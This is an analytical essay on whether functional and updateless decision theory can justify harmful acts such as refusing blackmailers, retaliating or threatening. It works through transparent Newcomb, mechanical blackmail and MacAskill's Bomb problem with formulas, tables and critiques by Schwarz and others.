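# Can functional and updateless decision theory justify harmful actions?

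## How the theories choose, and how they could recommend harm

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice on which an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is used, including in the calculations of anyone who tries to predict her. An agent who takes this literally may refuse a blackmailer who will carry out his threat, retaliate for an attack when it is too late to prevent it, or threaten people because they are likely to give in. Do the theories recommend such acts, and if so, does that justify the acts?

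The question drew wide attention in 2025, after killings that the press linked to people around the blogger Ziz LaSota. The press calls these people the Zizians, a name they do not use. On the website *The Zizians*, critics of the group say its members stretched FDT into a doctrine that surrender is never valid.

### The theories and their formulas

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Gary Drescher published in 2006, illustrates most of the dispute. An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 times out of 100 put $1,000,000 in box B if he expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise he left box B empty. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must decide whether to take both or only box B.

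Causal decision theory (CDT), the academic standard, recommends the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation, given what she now knows. She can see that box B is full, and nothing she does can empty it, so she takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's traditional rival, recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on her doing it. She already knows what is in box B, so leaving box A behind would only mean getting a thousand less, and she again takes both. But a good predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents who choose by CDT or EDT almost always find box B empty.

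Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offered FDT as the remedy. Its rule is to choose the output that would be best if every instance and prediction of your decision procedure gave that output. They write all three theories in a common form, in which the agent picks the act *a* that maximises an expected value:

EDT: E( V | ACT = a, OBS = x )

CDT: E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

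FDT: E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )

V is the value the agent places on the outcome, and E is its expectation under her beliefs, which are a probability distribution P. ACT is her physical act, OBS is what she observes, and x is the observation she has made. The vertical bar means "given that". The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The graph G records which variables are downstream of which. In CDT, the graph contains only causes and effects. FDT adds a variable for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on P, G and x, and she imagines changing that output instead of her physical act.

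Whatever has a *subjunctive dependence* on the output changes along with it. Two events are related in this way when both depend on the output of the same computation, even if neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048, both show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them getting a different sum while the other does not. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and one could have been green without changing the other's color. On this view, an accurate predictor is like a second calculator working on the agent's problem.

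In the box case, suppose the agent's procedure returns "take only B" when she sees both boxes full. With probability 0.99 the predictor has foreseen this and she gets the million. With probability 0.01 he has erred, box B is empty, and she takes the thousand in box A. The expected value is $990,010. If her procedure instead returns "take both", box B is empty with probability 0.99 and the expected value is $11,000. So FDT recommends taking only B when she sees both boxes full.

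Although she can see that box B is full, when she considers taking both boxes she imagines a world in which it is probably empty. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this consequence, but deny that it involves any belief in signals travelling back in time. The agent declines to imagine her own procedure behaving differently while an accurate prediction of it stays the same.

UDT is older. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked how an algorithm that has access to its own source code, and to a string containing all its memories and sensory data, should pick its output. His answer acquired the name "updateless" only later. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

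EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over every E

Here f is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the probability of E supposing the agent implements f, and U(E) is the value of E to her. Before observing anything, she finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility, EU. When she observes X, she takes the action that f* assigns to it. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that stores f* never needs to calculate expected utility again.

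Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky published in 2010, belongs to the same family as UDT and FDT, called logical decision theory (LDT). Like them, TDT considers what would follow from different outputs of a computation, but it picks an act in each state of knowledge rather than a whole policy.

### What the agent varies, and whether she updates

The formulas differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. They differ in what the agent varies when she considers an option (the causes she sets in motion, the evidence her act provides, or the output of a computation) and in whether she takes account of what she has already observed. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two with a diagram that pairs each variable with a second variable, its mechanism. The mechanism for the agent's decision is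 her decision rule, which fixes what she would do on each observation, and the prediction depends on this rule.

CDT sets the decision directly, which breaks its link to the rule, so the act no longer carries any information about the prediction. EDT keeps the links intact and conditions on the decision, but it also conditions on the observation. An agent who can see into box B therefore learns nothing more about its contents from her own act. FDT sets the rule and does not condition on the observation, so a change in the rule affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

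There are three ways of considering an option, and each can be used with or without updating, which gives six theories. MacDermott and colleagues test them on the transparent boxes and on a prisoner's dilemma between twins, two agents with identical source code who each choose to cooperate or defect. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

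| Theory | What varies with the option | Updates first? | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Whatever the act is evidence for | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Whatever the act causes | Yes | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Whatever depends on the computation | Yes | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Whatever the rule is evidence for | No | Take only B | Cooperate |
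| Updateless CDT | Whatever the rule causes | No | Take only B | Defect |
| FDT | Whatever depends on the computation | No | Take only B | Cooperate |

Subjunctive dependence separates FDT from updateless CDT in the twin dilemma, but it makes no difference with the transparent boxes, where every theory that updates recommends taking both boxes and every theory that does not update recommends taking one. A causal theorist who picked whole policies in advance would therefore give much of the same disturbing advice as FDT, even after rejecting its talk of computations, which many readers find obscure. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an updateless version of CDT already recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer who predicts his victim's behavior. It recommends paying only when the blackmailer bases his prediction on information about the victim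 from before she adopted her policy.

Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, shows most clearly how far updatelessness can go. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails he asks the agent for money, and on heads he pays her a larger sum, but only if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so she will never receive the larger sum. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives the updateless answer, which is that she pays because her decision affects both branches and both carry equal weight. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change her decision, whereas an agent following TDT would keep the money.

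FDT and UDT share the last row of the table but differ in some details. In the published form of FDT, the agent picks an act for the observation at hand, while a UDT agent picks a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer the policy version, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Threats and deterrence are such dilemmas, so the policy version is the safer reading for them. Dai meant UDT to be evidential, so its agent conditions on what her algorithm returns, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on it. MacDermott and colleagues still group the two theories together, because their inventors appear to have had the same kinds of dependence in mind. They add that neither theory has a full formal definition, which makes any comparison somewhat loose.

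### Two senses of "justify"

A theory might justify an act by showing that it serves the agent's goals, whatever those are, or by showing that it is morally permissible. FDT and UDT can do only the first. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a theory of instrumental rationality in their paper's subtitle, and they quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that rival decision theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated," not about what is valuable. The paper's closing claim is also conditional on what the agent wants. If she wants as much utility as she can get, she should choose as FDT says.

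Soares and Fallenstein likewise start from a given set of preferences, and note that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes those preferences. Their agent does not care how her twin fares in the prisoner's dilemma. She cooperates because identical agents can reach only two payoffs, and cooperating gets her the higher one. The UDT formula works equally well whether U measures the welfare of humanity, a bank balance or the satisfaction of a grudge.

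The two senses are easy to confuse because they often favour the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the transparent boxes have the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, a story about a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift if she will pay him 1,000 dollars in the city. He cannot enforce the promise, but he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For her, dying would be as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars. Paying once she is safe corresponds to leaving box A behind, yet some philosophers who would take both boxes think that she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that moral considerations may be influencing this judgement, since a traveller who refuses betrays someone who saved her life.

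FDT's reason for paying has nothing to do with betrayal, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose the driver asks the traveller to injure a stranger when she arrives, instead of paying him, and that she counts doing so as a loss of c, measured by how much she minds. Her expected loss is 0.99c + 10,000 if her policy is to do it and 990,000 if her policy is to refuse. Under FDT, she should therefore injure the stranger for any c below roughly 989,900. Under CDT, once she is in the city, she should refuse for any c above zero. The injury enters the calculation only through c, so she will refuse if she minds enough, but nothing in the theory corrects indifference to strangers.

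CDT can recommend harm too, because any theory that maximises a given utility will recommend harm to someone whose goals reward it. For example, CDT will recommend theft to a thief who is sure to get away with it if theft serves his goals. The LDT family adds a narrower class of harms, those that bring the agent no benefit at the moment when she commits or accepts them.

### Three routes to harm

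An agent may accept a harm now for the sake of a policy. If a blackmailer can predict her answer, FDT recommends that she refuse even after the blackmail letter arrives, because agents who refuse seldom receive such letters. Refusing then lets the threatened damage happen. In the usual example the damage falls on the agent, but in practice it may fall on people who had no part in choosing the policy, such as a hostage, an employee or a family.

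She may also inflict a punishment that no longer helps. A policy of retaliation deters attackers who foresee it. If somebody attacks anyway, retaliating doesn't undo the attack, and it usually harms her as well as the attacker. Under CDT, she would retaliate only if doing so would influence what people do next. An updateless agent retaliates regardless, because she chose her policy for its average result across all the possible cases, including the one in which it fails to deter.

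Finally, an agent may threaten those who would yield. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, that shows why this can be attractive. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives her own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that can simulate her completely. She reasons that it will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets less money even though it is the better predictor. Nobody makes a threat in this game, but the same reasoning applies if the demand for nine dollars becomes "I will destroy something of yours unless you concede". Such a policy can score very well under the UDT formula, because the destruction happens only in improbable courses of events. Unlike the victim of blackmail and the avenger,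 who respond to somebody else's aggression, the threatener is the one who starts it.

The arithmetic behind refusing and punishing is the same. Let p be the probability that the bad situation arises if the agent's policy is harsh, and q the probability that it arises if her policy is mild. Let H and S be what the situation costs her under the harsh and the mild policy. The harsh policy is better when

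p · H < q · S

H is larger than S, since by assumption harshness does not pay once the situation has arisen. Everything therefore turns on how far the policy pushes p below q. For a threat, let r be the probability that the target resists, g the gain if he yields, and k the cost to the threatener of carrying the threat out. Compared with leaving him alone, threatening pays when

(1 − r) · g > r · k

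The harm to the target appears in neither formula, except so far as the agent cares about it.

### The general argument

The reasoning common to these cases runs from facts about prediction to a conclusion about what the agent may do:

1. The agent has certain goals, and the theory takes them as given.
2. What other agents do depends on what her decision procedure would do in a situation S, because they predict that procedure or run a copy of it.
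3. Judged before she observes anything, a policy of doing the harmful act A in S serves her goals better than any other policy, even counting the occasions on which S arises regardless.
4. A rational agent does in S what the best policy prescribes, even if the act no longer does her any good there.
5. Therefore it is rational for her to do A in S.
6. If her goals are morally good ones, whatever it is rational for her to do is morally permissible.
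7. Therefore, if her goals are morally good ones, A is morally permissible.

Decision theory covers the argument only up to step 5. Premise 6 is an ethical claim, which neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Soares and Fallenstein defend in these papers. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, might accept it for an agent who gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Someone who thinks people have rights will reject it even then, because a person who suffers for the sake of a policy may have done nothing to deserve it.

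Philosophers have mainly disputed premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by arguing that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take only box B if they had warning, and that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as though one had. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept the awkward result that it can be rational to bind yourself today against what it will be rational to do tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma at hand. The limit is necessary because anyone can invent a predictor who rewards people for picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that fairness still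 lacks a formal definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares rate a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent to have it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this measure in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He replies that an agent in front of two full boxes is certain to get a thousand dollars more by taking both, so taking both is rational, even though most people who do so leave poor. A more recent critique, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, states the principle behind this objection, which is that decision theories assess decisions, and which dispositions are good to have is a separate subject. One commenter called that tendentious, which is partly fair, since the definition settles the dispute by deciding what "rational" covers. But even if it would be good to be the sort of person who retaliates, that does not obviously give anyone a reason to retaliate once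 the missiles have landed.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to keep the theories' advice while dropping the claim about rationality. It describes the pull towards following through as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. The post presents this as a change of framing that leaves the recommendations the same, but the change may matter more than that for harmful acts, because a tie to one's past self resembles a promise. Most people believe that some promises ought to be broken, especially when keeping them would injure a third party.

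Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, and they can be false even when premise 4 is true. Prediction need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a predictor who is right nine times out of ten already puts the agent in this type of dilemma. But the agent does have to know what depends on her decision procedure and what merely resembles it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's largest open problem is perhaps the lack of a method for learning this from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues go further and say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find this out. An agent who overestimates the dependence will adopt harsh policies that deter nobody. In that case p equals q, the harsh policy has a worse expected outcome than the mild one, and FDT and UDT, applied to the actual facts, advise against it.

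## Refusing a blackmailer who predicts your answer

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the first route to harm, accepting a loss for the sake of a policy, with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that sends her a letter demanding $1,000 and publishes the information unless she wires him the money within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and he can't stop the program once it is running. He would like the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program only if he predicts that she will pay on receiving the letter. To begin with, his predictions are perfect. The dollars stand for how much the agent cares about each outcome, so she minds publication a thousand times as much as paying.

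### What the theories recommend once the letter has arrived

An agent who follows CDT reasons that the program is already running and that nothing she does can affect the blackmailer's decision to run it. She would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. An agent who follows EDT also pays, because she too takes the letter as given when she compares her options. The blackmailer can predict this, so he knows he can safely threaten either of them.

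Both would have committed beforehand to refusing if they could, just as they would have committed to taking only box B. Soares and Fallenstein, who published an earlier version of the story, point out that someone who follows CDT would design an agent for this situation that refuses, but would pay if they were in the situation themselves.

An agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if her decision procedure, given the letter as its input, returned one answer or the other:

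1. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer has predicted this and runs the program. She receives the letter, pays, and loses $1,000.
2. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer has predicted that as well and never runs the program. She receives no letter and loses nothing.
3. Losing nothing is better than losing $1,000, so she refuses.

She reasons this way even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she isn't ignoring evidence, because she uses the letter to determine which output of her procedure to consider. Without a letter, she would have considered a different one. But she doesn't use the letter to rule out the outcome in which the blackmailer never wrote to her. She also doesn't wish she could follow CDT just for today, because a procedure that makes such exceptions would pay, and the blackmailer would have predicted the exception.

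An agent who follows UDT reaches the same answer by comparing policies before any letter comes. The blackmailer sends a letter only if her policy is to pay, which would lose her $1,000, so she refuses. Soares and Fallenstein say such an agent acts as if she couldn't tell whether she was facing the real threat or was only part of the blackmailer's forecast.

Their version also extends this reasoning to predictions based on an earlier copy of the agent. The agent is an AI that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has its source code. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, and he wants $100 million to deactivate it. In a variant called retro blackmail, he has only the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to attack. If it follows CDT, it does not commit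 to refusing, because the researcher is studying an old copy whose behavior it can no longer influence. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid becoming the kind of agent that refuses. An agent that follows UDT expects the old copy to reason exactly as it does, so it commits to refusing and the researcher leaves it alone. It is doubtful that somebody's old impression of a human being depends in this way on the decision procedure she uses today.

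FDT and CDT agree about some demands for money. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's stories, a homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor writes to ask her for $1,000, and says he writes only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying can't get rid of termites. Refusing does need a defense in mechanical blackmail, where paying would stop the program.

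### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

A perfect predictor never writes to someone who will refuse, so an FDT agent, who would refuse, never receives a blackmail letter from one. Some defenders conclude that a case in which she gets the letter, refuses and is ruined is contradictory and can't count against the theory. This defense fails if the blackmailer can make mistakes, as any real one can.

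Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a blackmailer who sometimes predicts wrongly. If the probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay is 0.0009, a refuser loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent who has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she should pay if the chance of error is 0.011 per cent, which looks like a slip for 0.11 per cent, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at the printed figure.

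The comparison between a harsh and a mild policy applies here, with refusing as the harsh one. Neither paper states the general rule for blackmail, and the arithmetic from here on is an extension of theirs. Let a be the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who would pay, and b the probability that he threatens someone who would refuse. The average losses are:

Paying: 1,000 · a

Refusing: 1,000,000 · b

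Refusing is the better policy only if b/a is below 1/1,000. Two examples show how much depends on b:

| Chance that a payer receives a threat (a) | Chance that a refuser receives one (b) | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | $990 | $100 | Refuse |

The blackmailer in the top row predicts correctly for 99% of people who would pay and 99% of people who would refuse. This blackmailer is as accurate as the predictor in the transparent boxes, yet FDT and UDT recommend giving in. With the boxes, the agent gives up $1,000 for a much better chance of $1,000,000. By refusing the blackmailer, she risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, which makes sense only if the risk is tiny. These theories imply "never give in" only when threats depend very closely on the target's policy.

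How closely they respond depends on the blackmailer's incentives as well as his skill. The blackmailer in the story gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so a threat is worth making only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure she will pay. A blackmailer who loses nothing by publishing has no reason to be so careful. He can send the same demand to everyone on a stolen mailing list, and then b equals a and refusing only makes the agent worse off. Refusing may still discourage him from trying again, but that is a causal benefit, which CDT also counts.

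The size of the demand also matters. If the blackmailer demands D and can do damage L, refusing is the better policy when b/a is below D/L. Soares and Fallenstein's trading agent faces a demand for $100 million and a threatened loss of $150 million, so the threshold is two-thirds, and refusing can be right even against a rather poor predictor. A small demand backed by a large threat lowers the threshold. With b at 0.0001 and a at 0.99, as in the bottom row of the table, an FDT agent who stands to lose $1,000,000 should give in to any demand below about $101, so a blackmailer who knows this can get $100.

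In practice the agent rarely knows a and b. Under UDT she works them out from her prior, the probabilities she assigns before observing anything, and a small difference in the prior can reverse her answer. Suppose someone is certain to get hold of her secret. Most blackmailers predict perfectly and threaten only people who will pay, but a share m threaten everyone. Someone who would pay is always threatened, so a is 1, and someone who would refuse is threatened only by an indiscriminate blackmailer, so b is m. She refuses if she starts out believing that m is 1/2,000, when refusing costs her $500 on average, but pays if she starts out believing that it is 1/500, when refusing costs $2,000.

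If the letter reaches an agent who refuses, she can infer that the sender is indiscriminate, because a perfect predictor would not have written to her. Refusing this sender does no good, but she still refuses because she chose her answer by weighing both kinds of blackmailer in the proportions she originally expected. UDT lets her answer depend on what the letter looks like, so she might pay a circular and refuse a letter that shows close knowledge of her character. But if all the letters look the same, inferring which kind of blackmailer she has met does not change her answer. UDT provides no rule for choosing the prior, so two agents with the same values and the same letter can rationally give opposite answers.

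### Schwarz's objection

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that refusing can be irrational even when a policy of refusing has better expected results. He refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his reasons in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If she demands hush money and he responds by exposing her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, and both suffer. Paying is better for him, and because Stormy knows this, she has reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually take such cases to show that it can be better to be irrational, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares take them to show that refusing is rational.

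Schwarz then lowers the payment to $1, which you would pay once to stop a blackmailer who could ruin you. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but Schwarz objects that you have already received one and can no longer avoid it. He adds two conditions to rule out easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting your answer but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could end up in this position. You are also certain never to face anything like it again, so refusing can't send a useful signal to anyone.

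A commenter called James objected in 2022 that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. He is right about most blackmailers. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when refusers receive threats less than a millionth as often as payers. In both rows of the table above, FDT recommends paying the dollar, as Schwarz does. Schwarz replied that FDT still recommends refusing at some level of reliability short of perfection. That is also true, and it is enough for his objection, though the objection now concerns a blackmailer who almost never threatens someone who would refuse.

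Schwarz also finds it strange that FDT favors refusing mostly because of a scenario in which nobody threatens the agent, so she never refuses anything. Someone who wonders what would happen if she refused normally imagines herself refusing. One defender, whose reply another reader quoted in the comments, suggests that the person holding the letter may be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's suggestion has some force if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of his victim, but judging her by her reputation doesn't create a second person who could be reading the letter.

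The main reply to Schwarz is that we should judge rationality by how a policy fares, and that refusers fare better. He answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the $1 demand, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT does better only if we also count the demands its followers never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer would count these when designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours. But he prefers to judge a decision theory by how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

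Neither test is neutral between CDT and FDT. Schwarz holds the agent's situation fixed and compares acts, as CDT does, while Yudkowsky and Soares let the situation vary with the policy, as FDT does. Each side wins by its own standard, so we can't use the scores to choose between the standards. The same conflict between the best disposition and the best act will be starker in the Bomb problem.

Even by the policy standard, Schwarz doubts that FDT always wins. He imagines a man deciding whether to have a child, knowing that fatherhood would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having the child, whereas a man who follows CDT declines and is happier. One commenter objected that the comparison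 is unfair because the CDT follower's existence doesn't depend on what his own theory recommends. The objection has some merit, but the case still shows that an agent following FDT must consider what would happen if FDT *in general* gave different advice, which can involve much more than her own reputation.

Schwarz raises the same doubt with another example in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He imagines a demon who rewards people for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, where the agent can't see into box B. The demon gives $1,001,000 to anyone with that disposition and $1,000 to anyone disposed to take one box. Which disposition is better depends on whether you are more likely to meet this demon or the original predictor. A reader replied that people reward trustworthiness every day and that vengeful demons are rare. That is probably right,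 but it is a claim about our world that decision theory alone can't establish. UDT can accommodate the example, since an agent who thought the demon more likely would choose her policy accordingly. The equivalent in blackmail is a gang that deliberately attacks known refusers. If this makes b greater than a, paying is the better policy.

Schwarz argues that a CDT agent can also get the benefits of refusal if he has the right motives. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, CDT tells him to refuse, and Stormy will leave him alone if she knows this. James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with her strategy, and that we can't compare decision theories at all if we may adjust the goals. This seems a fair criticism of Schwarz's decision theory. But evolution and upbringing do shape what people care about, and many people who refuse blackmailers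 are probably acting from pride or anger, without thinking about subjunctive dependence. Pride is not obviously a safer motive than FDT's reasoning, since a proud man wants his blackmailer to suffer and an FDT agent can refuse without wanting that.

### When the harm falls on other people

So far the agent has borne the cost of her own policy. But the blackmailer's file might also expose her employees or her family. Let h be the total loss to such people if he publishes it, and w the weight she gives their losses relative to her own. Refusing is now the better policy only if

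b/a < 1,000 / (1,000,000 + w · h)

If she doesn't care about them, w is zero and the threshold stays at 1/1,000, no matter how badly they would suffer. The more she cares, the better the blackmailer's predictions have to be before she should refuse.

The blackmailer in the bottom row of the table threatens 99 per cent of payers and one refuser in 10,000. Suppose that publication would cost other people $20,000,000. An agent who ignores their losses refuses, which on average saves her $890 compared with paying but costs them $2,000. An agent who gives their losses the same weight as her own pays, because refusing costs $2,100 in total on average and paying costs $990. Both agents follow FDT correctly, and they choose differently only because one of them counts other people's losses.

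Her refusal policy protects her by exposing these other people to a risk they would not otherwise face, and they gain nothing from it. In the story, a payment always stops the program, so they would be safe if her policy were to pay, however often the blackmailer wrote to her. Because she refuses, they lose h whenever he makes a mistake. Paying would also put people at risk if blackmailers took the money and published anyway, or used it to attack someone else. Refusing might then protect those people, but a CDT agent who cared about them would take this into account as well.

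The virus in Soares and Fallenstein's example would cause a massive market crash, but their comparison includes only the trading agent's own losses. If other investors would lose $15 billion, and the agent cared about their money as much as its own, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to less than 1/150. Refusing looked reasonable against a mediocre predictor, but it would now require a very good one.

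Impartial goals weaken the case for refusing still further. An agent who cares equally about everyone, including the blackmailer, does not count the $1,000 as a loss when it changes hands. Any chance that refusing leads to publication then counts against refusing, unless the payment would encourage more blackmail or finance some other harm. The step from "rational" to "permissible" is most plausible for an agent with impartial goals, but in mechanical blackmail those goals give her the least reason to refuse.

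The refuser still has some defense, because the blackmailer starts the program and she only fails to stop it. Most people regard failing to prevent harm as less serious than causing it, especially when preventing it means giving in to a criminal. Yet most would also say that an employer who could save her staff from ruin for $1,000 ought to pay. If she replies that her policy usually keeps blackmailers away, she has explained why she adopted it, but not why her staff should suffer when it fails. She would have a better answer if they had known about the policy when they took the job and had accepted the risk.

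## Choosing certain death in the Bomb problem

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) devised a case where following FDT can lead to the agent's death and helps nobody else. The case has no opponent, so unlike an agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer, she isn't standing up to someone who means her harm.

In the Bomb problem, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and nothing there if he expected her to take Left. He made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. He also left her a note saying that he expected her to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is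 the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and she will never again face a choice that somebody has predicted.

Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, according to MacAskill, she should take Left and burn. The usual reasons for sticking to a harmful policy don't apply because the universe is otherwise empty. She has no reputation to protect and, unlike the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker, she owes nothing to anyone.

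### What each policy costs

The original wording doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, so a bomb in the real box can only mean that the predictor made a mistake. A policy of avoiding visible bombs then has no downside, and UDT recommends Right, as one of MacAskill's commenters pointed out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* specifies the missing detail in a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The arithmetic here uses that reading and keeps MacAskill's $100.

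Let e be the predictor's error rate and L the amount of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. Before the prediction, the average losses are:

Take Left even if it contains a bomb: e · L

Take Right if Left contains a bomb: (1 − e) · 100

On the first policy, the predictor almost always foresees her choice and leaves Left empty, so she takes it and loses nothing. On the second, he almost always puts the bomb in Left and she pays. If L is $10 million, the first policy costs her a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar on average, and the second costs $100. FDT compares these two figures even after she has seen the bomb. CDT and EDT take the bomb as given, so they compare $10 million with $100.

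How much she must value her life before FDT tells her to save it depends on the error rate:

| Predictor's error rate | FDT recommends Left if L is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $100 trillion trillion |

Heighn, who defended FDT in a 2023 debate on the web forum LessWrong, accepts the figure in the bottom row and thinks Left is correct for anyone who values her life at less than that. Someone who would refuse any risk of death to save $100 would take Right under FDT too. But hardly anyone lives like that, since driving across town to save $100 carries a far greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion.

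One of MacAskill's commenters thinks our reaction to the problem comes mostly from the huge numbers. Most people would not press a button that paid them $100 and carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death, although they take greater risks every day. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT then recommends Left whenever the error rate is below 1 in 11, so the agent knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. This is much less horrifying, but it is the same kind of choice, and a critic can still ask what she gained by paying the extra $900.

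A real person would also doubt the story, since the predictor might be a fraud or somebody might have planted the bomb for other reasons. Let m be the probability, before she sees anything, that Left contains a bomb whatever her policy is. Taking Left then costs her about m · L on average, while taking Right still costs about $100. If L is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if m is below 1 in 100,000. If m is higher, she should take Right, and FDT recommends this too. The Bomb problem therefore doesn't show what a follower of FDT would do with a real bomb. MacAskill stipulates away these doubts, which is reasonable because he wants to test the principle behind the theory.

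### The best agent and the best act

He thinks FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows the state of the world and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He considers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. One answer is that she is certain of whatever counts as her evidence. Another is that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

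Several defenders answered that, under Guaranteed Payoffs, the rescued traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker also shouldn't pay her driver, since she is already safe. An agent known to follow the principle could not make a credible promise if keeping it would leave her worse off. This is a good reason not to treat the principle as neutral, since it rules out FDT's most distinctive advice. But it doesn't show that the agent should take the bomb. The traveller may have a moral reason to pay, but nobody gains if the agent in Bomb burns, so someone can consistently pay the driver and take Right.

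MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two things that moral philosophers keep separate: the standard that makes an act right and the procedure for choosing acts. A theory can specify which acts are right without being a useful procedure for choosing them. Similarly, checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. Some rule-consequentialists judge sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so the right act may have worse results than another. MacAskill reads FDT as similarly indirect, because it defines an act as rational if the decision procedure with the best results would produce it. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to present the three as rivals.

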